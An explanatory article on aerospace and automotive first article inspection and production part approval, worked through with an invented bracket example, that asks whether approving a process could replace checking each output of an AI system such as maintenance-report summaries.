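# First article inspection and production part approval: approving a process instead of inspecting every output, and whether this works for AI outputs

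## Inspecting every item and approving the process

Aircraft and car makers use first article inspection and the production part approval process to establish that a manufacturing process can make a part correctly. In a first article inspection (FAI), the manufacturer takes an item from the first production run, checks every characteristic in its design and documents the results. In the production part approval process (PPAP), a supplier sends the customer a package of evidence about the part and how it is made, and the customer approves the package before series deliveries begin. The German car industry calls its version PPA. In all of these procedures, good evidence from early outputs lets the maker release later ones without full inspection, until something in the process changes. Organisations that use AI systems to produce text or code in bulk now face the question of whether they can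 do the same, because they produce more than their staff can check.

### One bracket, one hole

The drawing for a small aluminium bracket that holds a pipe inside an aircraft might specify a hole 10.00 mm across, plus or minus 0.05 mm. This is a requirement, a condition the finished bracket has to meet. The permitted range, from 9.95 to 10.05 mm, is the tolerance. Drawings need tolerances because no drill makes two identical holes. If the hole had to be exactly 10 mm, every bracket would be scrapped.

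The diameter of the hole is a characteristic, meaning one checkable requirement on an item. The bracket has many others, such as the distance from the hole to the edge, the alloy and the thickness of the coating. A hole of 10.07 mm is a nonconformance, a failure to meet a requirement, even if the bracket would still have held the pipe. Conversely, if the designer put the hole in the wrong place, brackets that conform to the drawing will not fit.

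Inspection means comparing a characteristic with its requirement by measuring, gauging or looking. To inspect the hole, a worker might use a plug gauge, a pin whose 9.95 mm end must go in and whose 10.05 mm end must not. Output verification means checking each output against its requirements before release.

The process is everything that turns a piece of aluminium into a bracket, including the machine and its program, the drill and how worn it is, the clamp, the coolant, the operator, and the order of the steps. Qualification means approving that process based on outputs it has already made, so that later outputs can leave the factory with less than full inspection. If the first few hundred holes all measure between 9.99 and 10.01 mm, the maker has a decent reason to believe that hole number 5,000 is good without measuring it. This holds only if the process is stable, meaning that its variation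 follows the same pattern over time. If someone swaps the clamp at bracket 3,000, the early measurements become weak evidence about the brackets made after the swap.

### Why makers do not inspect everything

Cost is the obvious reason. If checking a hole costs 1 euro and a bad hole that reaches the customer costs 500, checking every hole pays for itself only while more than one hole in 500 is bad, even if the check catches every bad hole. On an aircraft, a defect that escapes inspection can cost an enormous amount, so by the same calculation it can be worth checking a characteristic on every item if a defect in it would be dangerous, and on almost none if it would be trivial.

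Some tests destroy the part. Measuring the load at which the bracket breaks means pulling on it until it breaks, so a maker who tested every bracket this way would have none to sell. An inspector can't check some other properties on a finished part. Heat treatment gives the alloy its strength, but a badly treated bracket can look the same as a good one and have the same dimensions. For this reason, the industry counts heat treatment and welding among the "special processes" and controls them separately.

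Inspectors also miss defects. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports an experiment that Sandia National Laboratories ran for the US nuclear weapons agency. Eighty-two inspectors from the weapons sites, who did such work routinely, examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. The parts were small foil tabs, and each took about a minute to inspect. The inspectors missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), written while data collection was still under way, describes a design in which inspectors trained to 90% accuracy beforehand.

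Apply those rates to 10,000 brackets of which 100 are bad. The inspectors catch 85 bad brackets and pass 15. They also throw out 3,465 good ones. Among the 6,450 brackets that ship, about one in 430 is bad, where without inspection it would have been one in 100. So inspection helps, at the price of a third of the good output. (The share of good parts rejected was unusually high in this experiment, as See points out, and few factories would tolerate it.)

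See found in the full analysis that re-inspecting the tabs the first inspector felt unsure about was neither effective nor efficient, despite an early impression that it might raise accuracy. Experience does not reliably improve accuracy either. Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, showed photographs of jet engine blades to 50 people from an engine repair shop, who judged 86.8% of the clean blades correctly and 66.8% of the dirty ones. Dirt significantly reduced accuracy, but level of expertise made no significant difference.

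Such numbers apply only partly to the hole in the bracket. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Drury and colleagues give error rates of 20% to 30% as typical for most inspection tasks, but about one in a thousand as the minimum for very simple accept-or-reject checks. Checking a hole with a plug gauge belongs near that minimum, unlike looking for fine cracks and scratches. The paper also reports that engineers who write inspection procedures often assume visual inspection will be 100% accurate and build on that assumption.

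Some industries still inspect every item. According to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*, makers of injectable drugs must look at every filled and sealed container, and they often check a sample afterwards to see whether the inspection worked. Full inspection is practical here because every container is available and looking at it does no damage, and it is important because a contaminated dose would go straight into a patient. The extra sample is useful because even a full inspection can miss defects.

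Inspection also gets less useful as the process gets better. Colin Drury, in the same panel paper as See, points out that some production systems now expect and achieve about one defect in a million, a rate at which human detection becomes ineffective. A shop making 10,000 brackets a year at that rate would produce about one bad bracket a century. Drury suggests looking for the precursors of error instead. For example, if the average hole diameter has drifted from 10.00 to 10.03 mm, defects have become more likely even though every hole so far is within tolerance.

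### From Shewhart to Deming

That way of thinking goes back to Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell telephone companies, who proposed the control chart in 1924 and set out the theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). A control chart plots measurements from the process in time order, between limits calculated from the process's own past variation, so that a real change stands out from ordinary scatter. The bracket maker can use each gauge reading to accept or reject the bracket it was taken from, and a week of readings also gives evidence about the drill, and so about brackets that nobody measured.

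W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught Shewhart's ideas to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, turned them into advice for managers. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Deming's 14 Points* traces the list to his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* gives the third point as "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", followed by advice to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality into the product. Deming objected to relying on inspection as the source of quality, because sorting bad brackets from good ones doesn't fix the drill that made them. People sometimes misread this as permission to stop checking, which is dangerous if the process hasn't been improved, since the drill will still make bad brackets and no one will catch them.

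### Who sets the rules

The bracket's maker works under several layers of rules, and they differ in who stands behind them.

| Document or approval | Who is responsible for it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | The quality management system of any organisation |
| AS9100, in future IA9100 | International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG) | The same, with aerospace additions |
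| AS9102 | IAQG | First article inspection |
| AS9145 | IAQG | Product quality planning and part approval in aerospace |
| IATF 16949 | International Automotive Task Force (IATF) | The quality management system of car industry suppliers |
| PPAP manual | Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), United States | Part approval in cars |
| PPA | German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) | Part approval in cars, German version |
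| Production approval | Aviation authority of the state | Legal permission to produce aircraft and their parts |

ISO 9001 is the base standard. It covers how an organisation plans its work, controls it, and deals with nonconforming output, whatever the product. ISO 9000, which ISO (2026) reissued in May, defines the shared vocabulary. According to one of its principles, the "process approach", results become more consistent and predictable when an organisation manages its activities as linked processes. This principle states in general terms the idea behind qualification.

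ISO has just published a new edition of ISO 9001. Shortly beforehand, Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026* reported ISO's publication date and described the edition as an evolution of the 2015 text, with a transition of about three years for certified organisations. *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), already presents it as the recognised standard.

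The aerospace edition comes out later because AS9100 builds on ISO 9001, adding areas such as product safety, design version control and the prevention of counterfeit parts. According to the certification company NSF, the current versions, AS9100D in the Americas, EN 9100:2018 in Europe and JISQ 9100:2016 in Japan, are technically equivalent. The next edition will be called IA9100 everywhere. NASA's *Status of the Development of IA9100 Quality Management Systems Requirements* (2024) put its publication in the fourth quarter of 2026. By August 2026, *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change* (Lube, 2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027, and the British standards body BSI also expects early 2027. As of early October 2026, aerospace suppliers are therefore by all indications still working to the edition that the IAQG (2025) register dates to September 2016.

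The car industry has a parallel structure. The IATF, a group of carmakers and national trade associations, governs the IATF 16949 standard. Quality Magazine expects a revision of that standard 12 to 18 months after the new ISO 9001 comes out. The AIAG and the VDA supply the detailed procedures for approving parts.

Most of these requirements bind a supplier by contract, because the aircraft maker writes AS9100 and AS9102 into the purchase order. Production approval, however, is required by law, and an AS9100 certificate does not replace it. The Federal Aviation Administration grants it in the United States, and the aviation safety agency EASA or a national authority grants it in the European Union. The holder is responsible to the authority for what its suppliers deliver. The bracket shop usually has no approval of its own and works under its customer's, which is one reason the customer wants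 documented evidence from the first bracket.

### Ten thousand summaries a month

Suppose an airline uses an AI system to summarise the 10,000 reports its mechanics write each month, and maintenance planners work from the summaries. "AI system" here means the model version together with its instructions, tools and settings, and the software and hardware that run it. These correspond to the machine, drill, clamp and program in the bracket shop.

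At first sight, the vocabulary fits. A summary's requirements are to name the right aircraft and part, include every defect the mechanic reported, and add no others. A summary that leaves out a reported cracked fitting is a nonconformance. Output verification means someone compares each summary with its report. If this takes six minutes, the airline needs 1,000 hours of reading a month, or about six people working full time, who could perhaps write the summaries themselves instead.

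Could the airline read the first few hundred summaries carefully, approve the system, and then read only a sample? The bracket maker may do something like this because each bracket follows the same drawing and the drill works much the same from one day to the next. Every maintenance report is different, so it is unclear whether a few hundred good summaries support any conclusion about the next 10,000, or what would have to be true of the AI system for them to do so. The manufacturing rules may or may not help answer these questions.

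The pressure to stop reading every output is already measurable in software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up the AI tools at different times, the study could compare the change in each developer's monthly output after the switch with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

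Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise reflects a company-wide trend, and He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 for the gain within developers. The tools were not assigned at random. The company also did not limit spending on them, so the researchers regard the effects as an upper bound for the industry.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without a comment stayed at around half.

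The available measures give little sign that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but it is a poor guide to quality once reviewers have become more lenient. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, service incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

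That is roughly the evidence a bracket maker would have if it stopped measuring brackets and counted the ones customers returned. The evidence has some value, but it comes late and covers only the defects that somebody noticed. The bracket shop also works in a different order, gathering evidence before it approves the process and reducing inspection only after that. At the software company, volume rose first, and people reviewed less of the output because there were too few reviewers.

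## First article inspection under AS9102

AS9102 sets out how aerospace manufacturers perform and document a first article inspection. SAE International's *AS9102B Aerospace First Article Inspection Requirement* (2014) dates the first issue to August 2000 and Revision B to October 2014. The IAQG began another revision in mid-2019. Ferris writes in *Flight Worthy* (2022) that the aim was to bring the standard closer to the part of AS9100 on verifying production processes. Revision C followed on 28 June 2023, and IAQG's *Standards Register for Publication* (2026) lists it as current. Europe adopted it as EN 9102:2024, and iTeh's *EN 9102:2024* (2024) reproduces much of that text.

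### The first production run

The first production run is the first group of one or more parts that a manufacturer makes with the process it plans to use for those parts. The manufacturer takes one or more representative items, called first articles, from this run and checks every design characteristic on them.

AS9102 leaves out prototypes unless the contract includes them, because a prototype is not evidence about the production process. For example, an engineer might mill an early bracket by hand to see whether it clears a pipe. Even if that bracket matches the drawing perfectly, the shop will make the production brackets with a different machine, program and clamp. AS9102 also leaves out purchased software, for which Boeing's *First Article Inspection planning requirements* refers suppliers to a separate standard, AS9115.

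The first article need not be the first part off the production machine either. *AS9102 FAI Standard* (2025), a guide from the aircraft structures maker Sonaca NA, reprints a rule of the aerospace company Daher under which the first part may not qualify if the supplier changes the process after delivering it. *Supplier First Article Inspection Requirements* (2024), from the defence contractor L3Harris, is milder. It requires a supplier that used a temporary fixture, for example, to say so on the report, and L3Harris may ask for another report once the final process is running.

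Routine acceptance is the decision that a particular part may ship. Revision C added a note that a first article inspection is "not a product acceptance document". The note says that the inspection gives no assurance of conformance for acceptance purposes, and that a part without one isn't necessarily bad. This is slightly at odds with the promise of "assurance of product conformance at the start of production" in the same clause. The two are compatible if the promise is about what the process can produce and the note is about releasing individual parts.

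Customers still use the inspection to decide whether a supplier may start shipping. L3Harris, for example, wants an approved report before any shipment, but the supplier remains responsible for making every later part conform. The shop therefore needs separate grounds for releasing the second bracket and the 5,000th.

### Planning and numbering

The maker plans the inspection before the first production run. It decides who does what, what evidence each characteristic needs and which gauges are accurate enough. It also identifies the characteristics that must be checked partway through production because the finished part will hide them. If the customer allows only certain heat treaters or metal suppliers, the maker confirms that its work instructions and purchase orders name them. Boeing also expects suppliers to make sure that the people doing the inspection are competent.

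Revision B recommended planning but did not require it. IAQG's *First Article Inspection 9102B Updated FAQs* (2015) says makers "should" plan. Revision C requires a documented planning process, and IAQG's *9102 Summary of Changes* (2023) also lists a new step in which the maker verifies that it has finished the planning.

Next, someone numbers every requirement on the drawing, usually in small circles, a step known as ballooning. The numbered requirements include dimensions and also notes about material, coating and marking, which are easier to overlook. The IAQG told users of Revision B that they did not need a ballooned drawing as long as they could trace each result to its requirement. Revision C's definition of the report includes the ballooned characteristics.

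One line on a drawing can include several characteristics. If the bracket's drawing calls for a threaded insert "per specification", that specification has its own dimensions, and L3Harris wants the supplier to identify and check each one. The same goes for parts defined mainly in a 3D model. Most L3Harris drawings show only the critical features, so the supplier has to extract the rest from the model and apply the tolerances in the notes.

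L3Harris also sets a minimum number of points for measuring such features with a touch probe, a stylus that records where it meets the surface. A cylinder less than half an inch across needs five points at each level, and one shorter than an inch needs at least two levels. The bracket's 10 mm hole therefore needs at least ten points.

### The bracket on three forms

The maker records all this on three forms. The entries below are invented. They describe a shop that cuts and drills the bracket itself and sends it out for heat treatment and anodising, which grows a protective oxide layer on aluminium. The layout follows *AS9102C Numbered Explanation* (2025), in which the military vehicle maker General Dynamics Land Systems (GDLS) explains every field to its suppliers.

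Form 1 identifies the part and any parts inside it.

| Form 1 field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1, 2. Part number and name | PB-1040-1, pipe support bracket |
| 3. Serial number | N/A |
| 4. Report identifier | FAI-0117 |
| 5–7. Part revision, drawing, drawing revision | B, PB-1040, B |
| 9. Manufacturing process reference | Work order 58213, routing revision 3 |
| 13, 14. Type of inspection and reason | Detail part, full inspection, new part number |
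| 15–18. Parts in the assembly | N/A |
| 19. Documented nonconformance? | Yes |
| 20, 22. Verified by, reviewed by | M. Okafor, L. Brandt |

Field 9 matters most for qualification because it refers to the routing, the shop's ordered list of operations. This reference ties the measurements to the exact version of the process that produced them. Without it, the report would describe only the bracket that was measured.

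The shop would fill in fields 15 to 18 if it pressed a steel bushing into the hole and delivered the result under a new part number. The bracket would then be one part of an assembly and would have its own first article inspection. A standard bushing from a catalogue would need only a line on the form.

Form 2 lists materials, special processes and functional tests.

| Material or process | Specification | Supplier | Customer approved? | Certificate |
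|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7075 aluminium sheet, 5 mm | AMS-QQ-A-250/12 | Metal distributor | N/A | Mill report 88-4417 |
| Heat treatment | HT-210 | Outside heat treater | Yes | HT-9035 |
| Anodising | AN-115 | Outside plating shop | Yes | AN-2278 |

Form 2 does not list drilling and milling because it covers special processes and "not all processes", as the guide *AS9102C Form 2 Details* puts it. The results of drilling appear on Form 3. The bracket has no functional test, but for a valve, the maker would enter the numbers of the leak test procedure and the report showing that the valve passed. If the customer has to approve the heat treater and hasn't, the maker enters "No" and treats this as a nonconformance, even if the metal is fine.

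Form 3 has a row for each ballooned characteristic.

| No. | Location | Requirement | Result | Gauge | Nonconformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sheet 1, B3 | Hole diameter 10.00 ± 0.05 mm | 10.01 mm | | N/A |
| 2 | Sheet 1, B4 | Hole centre to edge 15.00 ± 0.10 mm | 15.14 mm | | NC-0312 |
| 3 | Sheet 1, C2 | Rivet holes 4.10 to 4.20 mm, 4 places | 4.13 to 4.16 mm | | N/A |
| 4 | Sheet 1, D5 | Corner radius 2.8 to 3.2 mm | Pass | Radius gauge, 2.8 to 3.2 mm | N/A |
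| 5 | Note 3 | Hardness at least 84 HRB | 87 HRB | | N/A |
| 6 | Note 4 | Coating 8 to 12 µm thick | 9.6 µm | | N/A |
| 7 | Note 5 | Part number marked and legible | Accept | | N/A |

The four rivet holes share a row because the drawing gives them a single requirement, and the maker may enter only the smallest and largest values. A hole that was out of tolerance would get its own row. The maker can attach a measuring machine's printout if it is numbered to match the balloons and gives actual sizes, not just each point's distance from its nominal position.

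A pass/fail result gives much less information than a measurement. Revision C accepts pass/fail results from a go/no-go gauge, so a shop that checked hole 1 with a plug gauge could write "pass", and the customer would not learn whether the hole was 10.00 mm or 10.049 mm.

Customers disagree about the gauge column. *AS9102C Form 3 Details* says it should stay empty when the result is a measured value, whereas GDLS wants the tool's type, number and calibration expiry date. When the forms are complete, one person verifies the report and another reviews it. Under AS9145, the report later becomes part of a larger approval package.

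### Who measures, and with what

First article inspection must, by definition, be independent, to reduce the effect of measurement error. The person who produced a characteristic cannot also check it, so the operator who drilled a hole cannot measure it for the report.

The rule on measuring equipment has softened, at least in wording. In an answer about Revision B, the IAQG said this equipment "needs to be different" from the equipment that made the characteristic. The Revision C text from iTeh says it "should be" different, and "should" marks a recommendation in this standard.

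The bracket's second characteristic shows why the recommendation is worth following. Suppose the milling machine finds the bracket's edge with a touch probe, and someone has entered the radius of the probe's tip wrong by 0.14 mm. The machine then misplaces the edge by 0.14 mm and drills the hole 15.14 mm from the real edge. If the operator measures the distance with the same probe, the error recurs and the machine reports 15.00 mm. A second person using that probe would get the same answer, but a separate measuring machine would show the mistake immediately.

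### Characteristics that disappear

Some characteristics can't be measured once the part is finished. After the shop presses in a bushing, for example, nobody can reach the wall of the hole behind it. The IAQG says to check these characteristics during manufacture, as long as later operations don't change them, or to cut a part open. If the shop cuts one open, it has to make at least one extra bracket in the first run.

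Strength is harder to verify because it depends on heat treatment, a special process whose faults appear only in use. Under Revision C, an outside heat treater can either fill in a first article report or supply a detailed certificate listing the design characteristics and results. The bracket's hardness reading of 87 supports the certificate, but the customer is largely relying on evidence about how the heat treater ran the furnace. The inspection report can look equally complete for the hole and the metal's strength, although the shop has measured only the hole directly.

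### When one characteristic fails

The hole in the hypothetical bracket is 0.04 mm too far from the edge. The inspector enters the measured value, adds the number of the nonconformance document and answers "yes" in field 19. Under Revision C, this field records only whether the report contains a documented nonconformance. Under Revision B, the maker would have ticked "FAI not complete" there.

AS9102 does not settle what happens to the bracket itself. The shop may scrap it, or the customer may accept it at 15.14 mm. Either way, the shop has to fix the cause and perform a partial first article inspection of all the affected characteristics on the next production run. Here that means the edge distance and anything else the machine located from the same edge. L3Harris requires this whatever it decides about the failed part. GDLS likewise counts a deviation it has approved as a nonconformance,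 and wants a partial inspection with the next conforming shipment.

According to a note in Revision C that Sonaca NA reprints, the results that the failure did not affect remain valid even if the bracket is scrapped. This makes sense if the purpose is to gather evidence about the process rather than to accept the bracket, because scrapping the bracket doesn't change the fact that the drill produced a 10.01 mm hole.

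### What a pass proves

A clean report proves that this process, as the maker ran it, produced at least one conforming item. It also shows that the maker understood the requirements, because the maker had to find each one and match it with evidence. The proof is slightly weaker if an item failed and the maker only partially inspected a later one. The hole was right on the first bracket and the edge distance was right on a later one, but the maker may not have confirmed that every characteristic was right on the same bracket. The maker can also spread the checks over several items from the start. *AS9102C Form 1 Details* advises recording every serial number in that case.

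A passed first article inspection is good evidence against mistakes that affect every part. If the programmer read a dimension in the wrong units, the buyer ordered the wrong alloy, or someone loaded a mirror image of the model, the first bracket will show the mistake, and the shop will find out before making 5,000 of them.

A first article inspection is poor evidence against mistakes that affect only some parts. If one bracket in ten came out bad at random, a single first article would still pass nine times out of ten. One measurement also doesn't show how much the parts vary. A hole of 10.01 mm could come from a drill whose holes all lie between 10.00 and 10.02 mm, or from one whose holes range from 9.90 to 10.12 mm. A maker who wants a defect rate therefore has to measure many more parts.

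The documents used to be less clear about this. In its answers for Revision B, the IAQG wrote that a first article inspection would provide "objective evidence of process capability as defined in this standard". Revision C removed the definition of capability and doesn't include this evidence in its list of what the inspection does. The IAQG's summary of changes gives no reason. A likely reason is that quality engineers use "process capability" for a statistic about how widely a process varies, which nobody can calculate from one part. Revision C still says that the inspection gives confidence that processes are "capable" of producing conforming product, but only in the everyday sense of being able to.

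This limited proof can also expire, so the maker has to consider a new full or partial inspection after events such as a change in design or process, or a two-year gap in production.

### An order for one bracket

Revision B exempted "unique single run production orders" unless the contract said otherwise. The wording in GlobalSpec gives out-of-production spares as an example, so the exemption would have covered an airline's order for a single replacement bracket for an aircraft no longer in production. Revision C has no such exemption. The change made no difference to some suppliers, because their customers had already removed the exemption by contract, as Boeing's *First Article Inspection* (2015) did for defence orders.

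The practical objection is cost. In the forum thread *First Articles on Spares and Stangers*, someone who sells spares complains about paying a supplier £50 for the first article inspection of a nameplate that cost about £2. The company might not sell another for two years, and by then the gap in production requires a new inspection. This is one person's anecdote, but the arithmetic will be similar for any cheap part that customers rarely order.

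The conceptual objection is more serious. Qualification saves inspection only on later outputs, and an order for one bracket has none. The shop verifies every characteristic of the only bracket it will deliver and writes a long report, but it saves no inspection.

The wording of Revision C covers such orders but does not resolve the difficulty. Under Revision B, the IAQG explained the first production run as the result of a process designed for "future production" of the same parts. The European text of Revision C drops the word "future", so a run of one fits the definition, although L3Harris keeps the word in its own rules for Revision C. The inspection can still be useful if another order follows, because the report gives that order a baseline. The independent check can also catch a misread drawing, which is arguably more likely on a part the shop has never made before.

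The best case for process evidence on a one-off order is that the shop can't measure some properties without destroying the part. It can't pull the only bracket until it breaks and then deliver it. The customer therefore relies on the heat treater's certificate for the strength of the metal. The certificate is useful evidence because the bracket is one of many parts treated in the same furnace with the same procedure, even if no other bracket like it is made.

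AS9102 allows some of this reasoning for ordinary characteristics too. Revision C, as quoted by Sonaca NA, lets a maker rely on an earlier approved inspection for identical characteristics of similar parts, if it produced them by identical means. If a shop has already qualified a 10 mm hole in a similar bracket, made on the same machine in the same way, it can refer back to that report and check only what is new. When asked under Revision B how similar the parts have to be, the IAQG gave the example of parts that come from the same processes and are the same except for a few characteristics. That covers a family of brackets well, but it gives no way to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies when the parts differ in more than a few respects.

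The airline's maintenance summaries are closer to one-off orders than to a run of brackets, because each report needs only one summary. A few requirements, such as naming the right aircraft, are nearly the same each time, so a good record of meeting them in earlier summaries may be evidence about the next one. The requirement to "include every defect the mechanic reported" is also worded the same each time, but meeting it takes different work for each report. A summary that correctly lists one worn seal is weak evidence that the system will find all six defects in a long and badly written report.

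## Production part approval in cars and aircraft

A clean first article report shows that a process made at least one good part. A carmaker about to order 200,000 brackets also needs to know whether the supplier can keep making good ones at the promised speed, with its usual operators on an ordinary shift. Part approval adds evidence about this by requiring the supplier to document how it makes the part, what could go wrong and how it would detect a problem, and to report the results of running the process under production conditions.

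The best-known version is AIAG's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) 4th edition* (2006), which was still the latest edition in June 2026. It is meant to establish whether the supplier understands the customer's requirements and whether the process "has the potential to produce product consistently meeting these requirements" in an actual production run at the quoted rate.

### Eighteen elements and a signature

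The full PPAP package has 18 elements. VDA's *Production Process and Product Approval (PPA)* (2026), the German counterpart, lists them all next to its own. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | PPAP elements |
|---|---|
| Define what the customer wants | 1 design records, 2 engineering change documents, 3 customer engineering approval |
| Describe the process and its risks | 4 design FMEA, 5 process flow chart, 6 process FMEA, 7 control plan |
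| Show that the measurements are sound | 8 measurement system analysis, 12 qualified laboratory documentation, 16 checking aids |
| Report what the process produced | 9 dimensional results, 10 material and performance test results, 11 initial process studies, 13 appearance approval report |
| Provide parts for comparison | 14 sample product, 15 master sample |
| Meet the customer's own rules and sign | 17 customer-specific requirements, 18 part submission warrant |

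A first article inspection covers much of the same information as the design records, dimensional results and test results. Most of the other elements are about the process. For example, the flow chart lists the steps in making the part, and the initial process studies show how much the important characteristics vary from part to part. The master sample is a part the supplier keeps to compare later production with what the customer approved.

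The evidence has to come from what the manual calls a significant production run, because a process can behave differently at full speed. A shop drilling ten brackets an hour can clear the chips by hand and let the drill cool. At 200 an hour, the drill runs hotter and wears faster, and the operator has less time to notice.

Even so, according to AIAG's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) 4th Edition Errata Sheet* (2006), only some customers require a separate "run at rate", a test of whether the line reaches its quoted output, before the supplier submits its warrant. A customer that does not require this test may never see proof that the line makes good parts at full speed, so the evidence can fall short of the manual's stated purpose.

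The warrant is the form on which the supplier takes responsibility for the package. Whoever signs it affirms that the samples "are representative of our parts" and were made by a process that meets all the manual's requirements. Measuring the samples can't establish that they are representative, so the customer relies partly on the signed warrant when drawing conclusions about unmeasured parts. For example, a supplier could pick the best five brackets out of 500 and report every dimension truthfully, and the customer would learn almost nothing about the other 495.

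The manual defines five submission levels, which determine how much of the package the customer sees. They range from the warrant alone to a review of all the evidence at the supplier's plant, but the supplier has to do the underlying work at every level. The customer then gives full approval, gives interim approval while the supplier fixes a problem, or rejects the submission.

### From failure analysis to control plan

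Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a structured way of listing what could go wrong. A design FMEA covers weaknesses in the part's design, and a process FMEA covers the steps of making it. For each step, a team writes down how it could fail, what the failure would do, what could cause it and which existing check would catch it. The team also rates how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur and how easily the failure would escape detection, usually from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

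A process FMEA for the bracket might include this row. The entries are invented.

| Step | Failure | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity, occurrence, detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill pipe hole | Hole larger than 10.05 mm | Pipe moves and wears through | Drill wears unevenly | Operator gauges the last bracket of each shift | 8, 5, 7 | Limit the drill's life and measure during the shift |

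The detection rating is poor because a drill that goes bad in the morning could spoil a whole shift's brackets before anyone measured one. The team therefore adds two controls, which go into the control plan:

| Characteristic | Tolerance | Measured with | Sample | Control method | Reaction plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe hole diameter | 10.00 ± 0.05 mm | Bore gauge | One bracket in 20 | Control chart, new drill after 400 holes | Stop, change the drill, measure every bracket since the last good reading |

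Measuring one bracket in 20 makes sense here because wear builds up over hundreds of holes, so the chart will probably show the diameter drifting before any hole is out of tolerance. If it doesn't, and bracket 260 is bad when bracket 240 was good, the shop follows the reaction plan and measures the 19 brackets in between to find any others that are bad.

Now suppose the likely cause is a metal chip that gets trapped under a bracket, tilts it, and falls out after spoiling that one bracket. Measuring every twentieth bracket would miss about 19 out of 20 of the spoiled ones, and a good reading on the next sample wouldn't show whether any brackets since the last sample were spoiled. The shop would need a control that works on every bracket, such as a sensor that stops the machine when a bracket isn't lying flat. Someone reading the control plan therefore needs the failure analysis to tell whether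 a sampling interval is sensible or nearly useless.

The airline from the earlier example could fill in the first half of such a row for its AI summaries. The failure is a summary that omits a defect, and the effect is that nobody plans the repair. The cause is much harder to identify, and without it the airline can't tell whether its bad summaries are more like the worn drill or the trapped chip.

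Even in a bracket shop, the process FMEA contains only the failures that someone thought of. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney tries to reduce this weakness. Its *Production Part Approval Process (ASQR-09.2)* (2025) requires suppliers' process FMEAs to take account of past nonconformances in the same product family, including those that reached a customer. When a supplier later has to correct a problem, it must also update whatever the problem affects in the approval package.

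### Eleven elements for aircraft parts

AS9145 brought part approval into aerospace as one step in a longer procedure called advanced product quality planning. The procedure has five phases, running from a product's concept through its life, and part approval is the fourth gate. By then, the supplier should have done most of the work. Pratt & Whitney wants the flow diagram, failure analysis and control plan developed while engineers are still designing the part and the process, when changing either is cheap.

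Pratt & Whitney's rules for suppliers follow AS9145 and also AS13100, which adds quality requirements for engine suppliers. They bind a supplier only if a purchase order or other contract document invokes them, and they generally exempt standard catalogue parts. Collins Aerospace, which belongs to the same group, applies AS9145 directly.

| Element | What Pratt & Whitney wants |
|---|---|
| 1. Design records | Drawings, models, specifications and the order with its quoted demand rate |
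| 2. Design risk analysis | A design FMEA, if the supplier designed the part |
| 3. Process flow diagram | Every operation from receiving material to shipping, including standard rework |
| 4. Process FMEA | The risks at each of those operations |
| 5. Control plan | Checks and reaction plans for as long as the supplier makes the part |
| 6. Measurement system analysis | Evidence that gauges and inspectors give consistent results |
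| 7. Initial process capability studies | At least 25 consecutive samples for key characteristics |
| 8. Packaging, preservation and labelling | Customer approval of the methods |
| 9. First article inspection report | The documented check of every design characteristic |
| 10. Customer requirements | Approval of part marking, and a production run |
| 11. Approval form | Sign-off, with approval forms from the supplier's own suppliers |

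A key characteristic is one whose variation significantly affects safety, fit, performance, service life or ease of production. For the bracket, that could be the hole diameter but not the corner radius. The capability study tests whether the key characteristic's variation stays within the tolerance with some margin.

The first article report is therefore one of 11 elements. It doesn't cover the production run in element 10, in which the supplier operates the process at the intended site with the production tools, gauges, instructions, materials and staff, and records the defect rate of everything it makes. Full approval requires at least 25 consecutive parts without a recorded quality problem or an active minor deviation, plus a second dimensional report on the 25th part or a later one.

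The second report can reveal a problem that grows over the run, such as a clamp that slowly works loose. The 25 clean parts are evidence against random defects, which a single first article usually misses. Assuming inspectors caught every bad part, a clean run of 25 would occur only about 7% of the time if one bracket in ten were bad, but about 78% of the time if one in 100 were bad.

Catching every bad part depends on the inspectors and gauges, so element 6 tests both. Measurement scatter may take up at most 20% of the tolerance. The tolerance for the bracket's hole spans 0.10 mm, so the scatter must stay within 0.02 mm. For pass/fail checks, Pratt & Whitney requires at least 90% agreement or a kappa of at least 0.8, a statistic that measures how reliably assessors agree. The weapons inspectors in the Sandia experiment would have failed a 90% test against the correct answers, whatever the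 mix of good and bad parts.

With Pratt & Whitney's approval, a supplier that makes many similar parts, such as brackets, can use one failure analysis, control plan or production run for the whole family, as long as it accounts for what is unique to each part. The list of elements it can share does not include the first article report or the capability study. For the capability study, however, Pratt & Whitney may accept charts that pool measurements from a family when runs are short.

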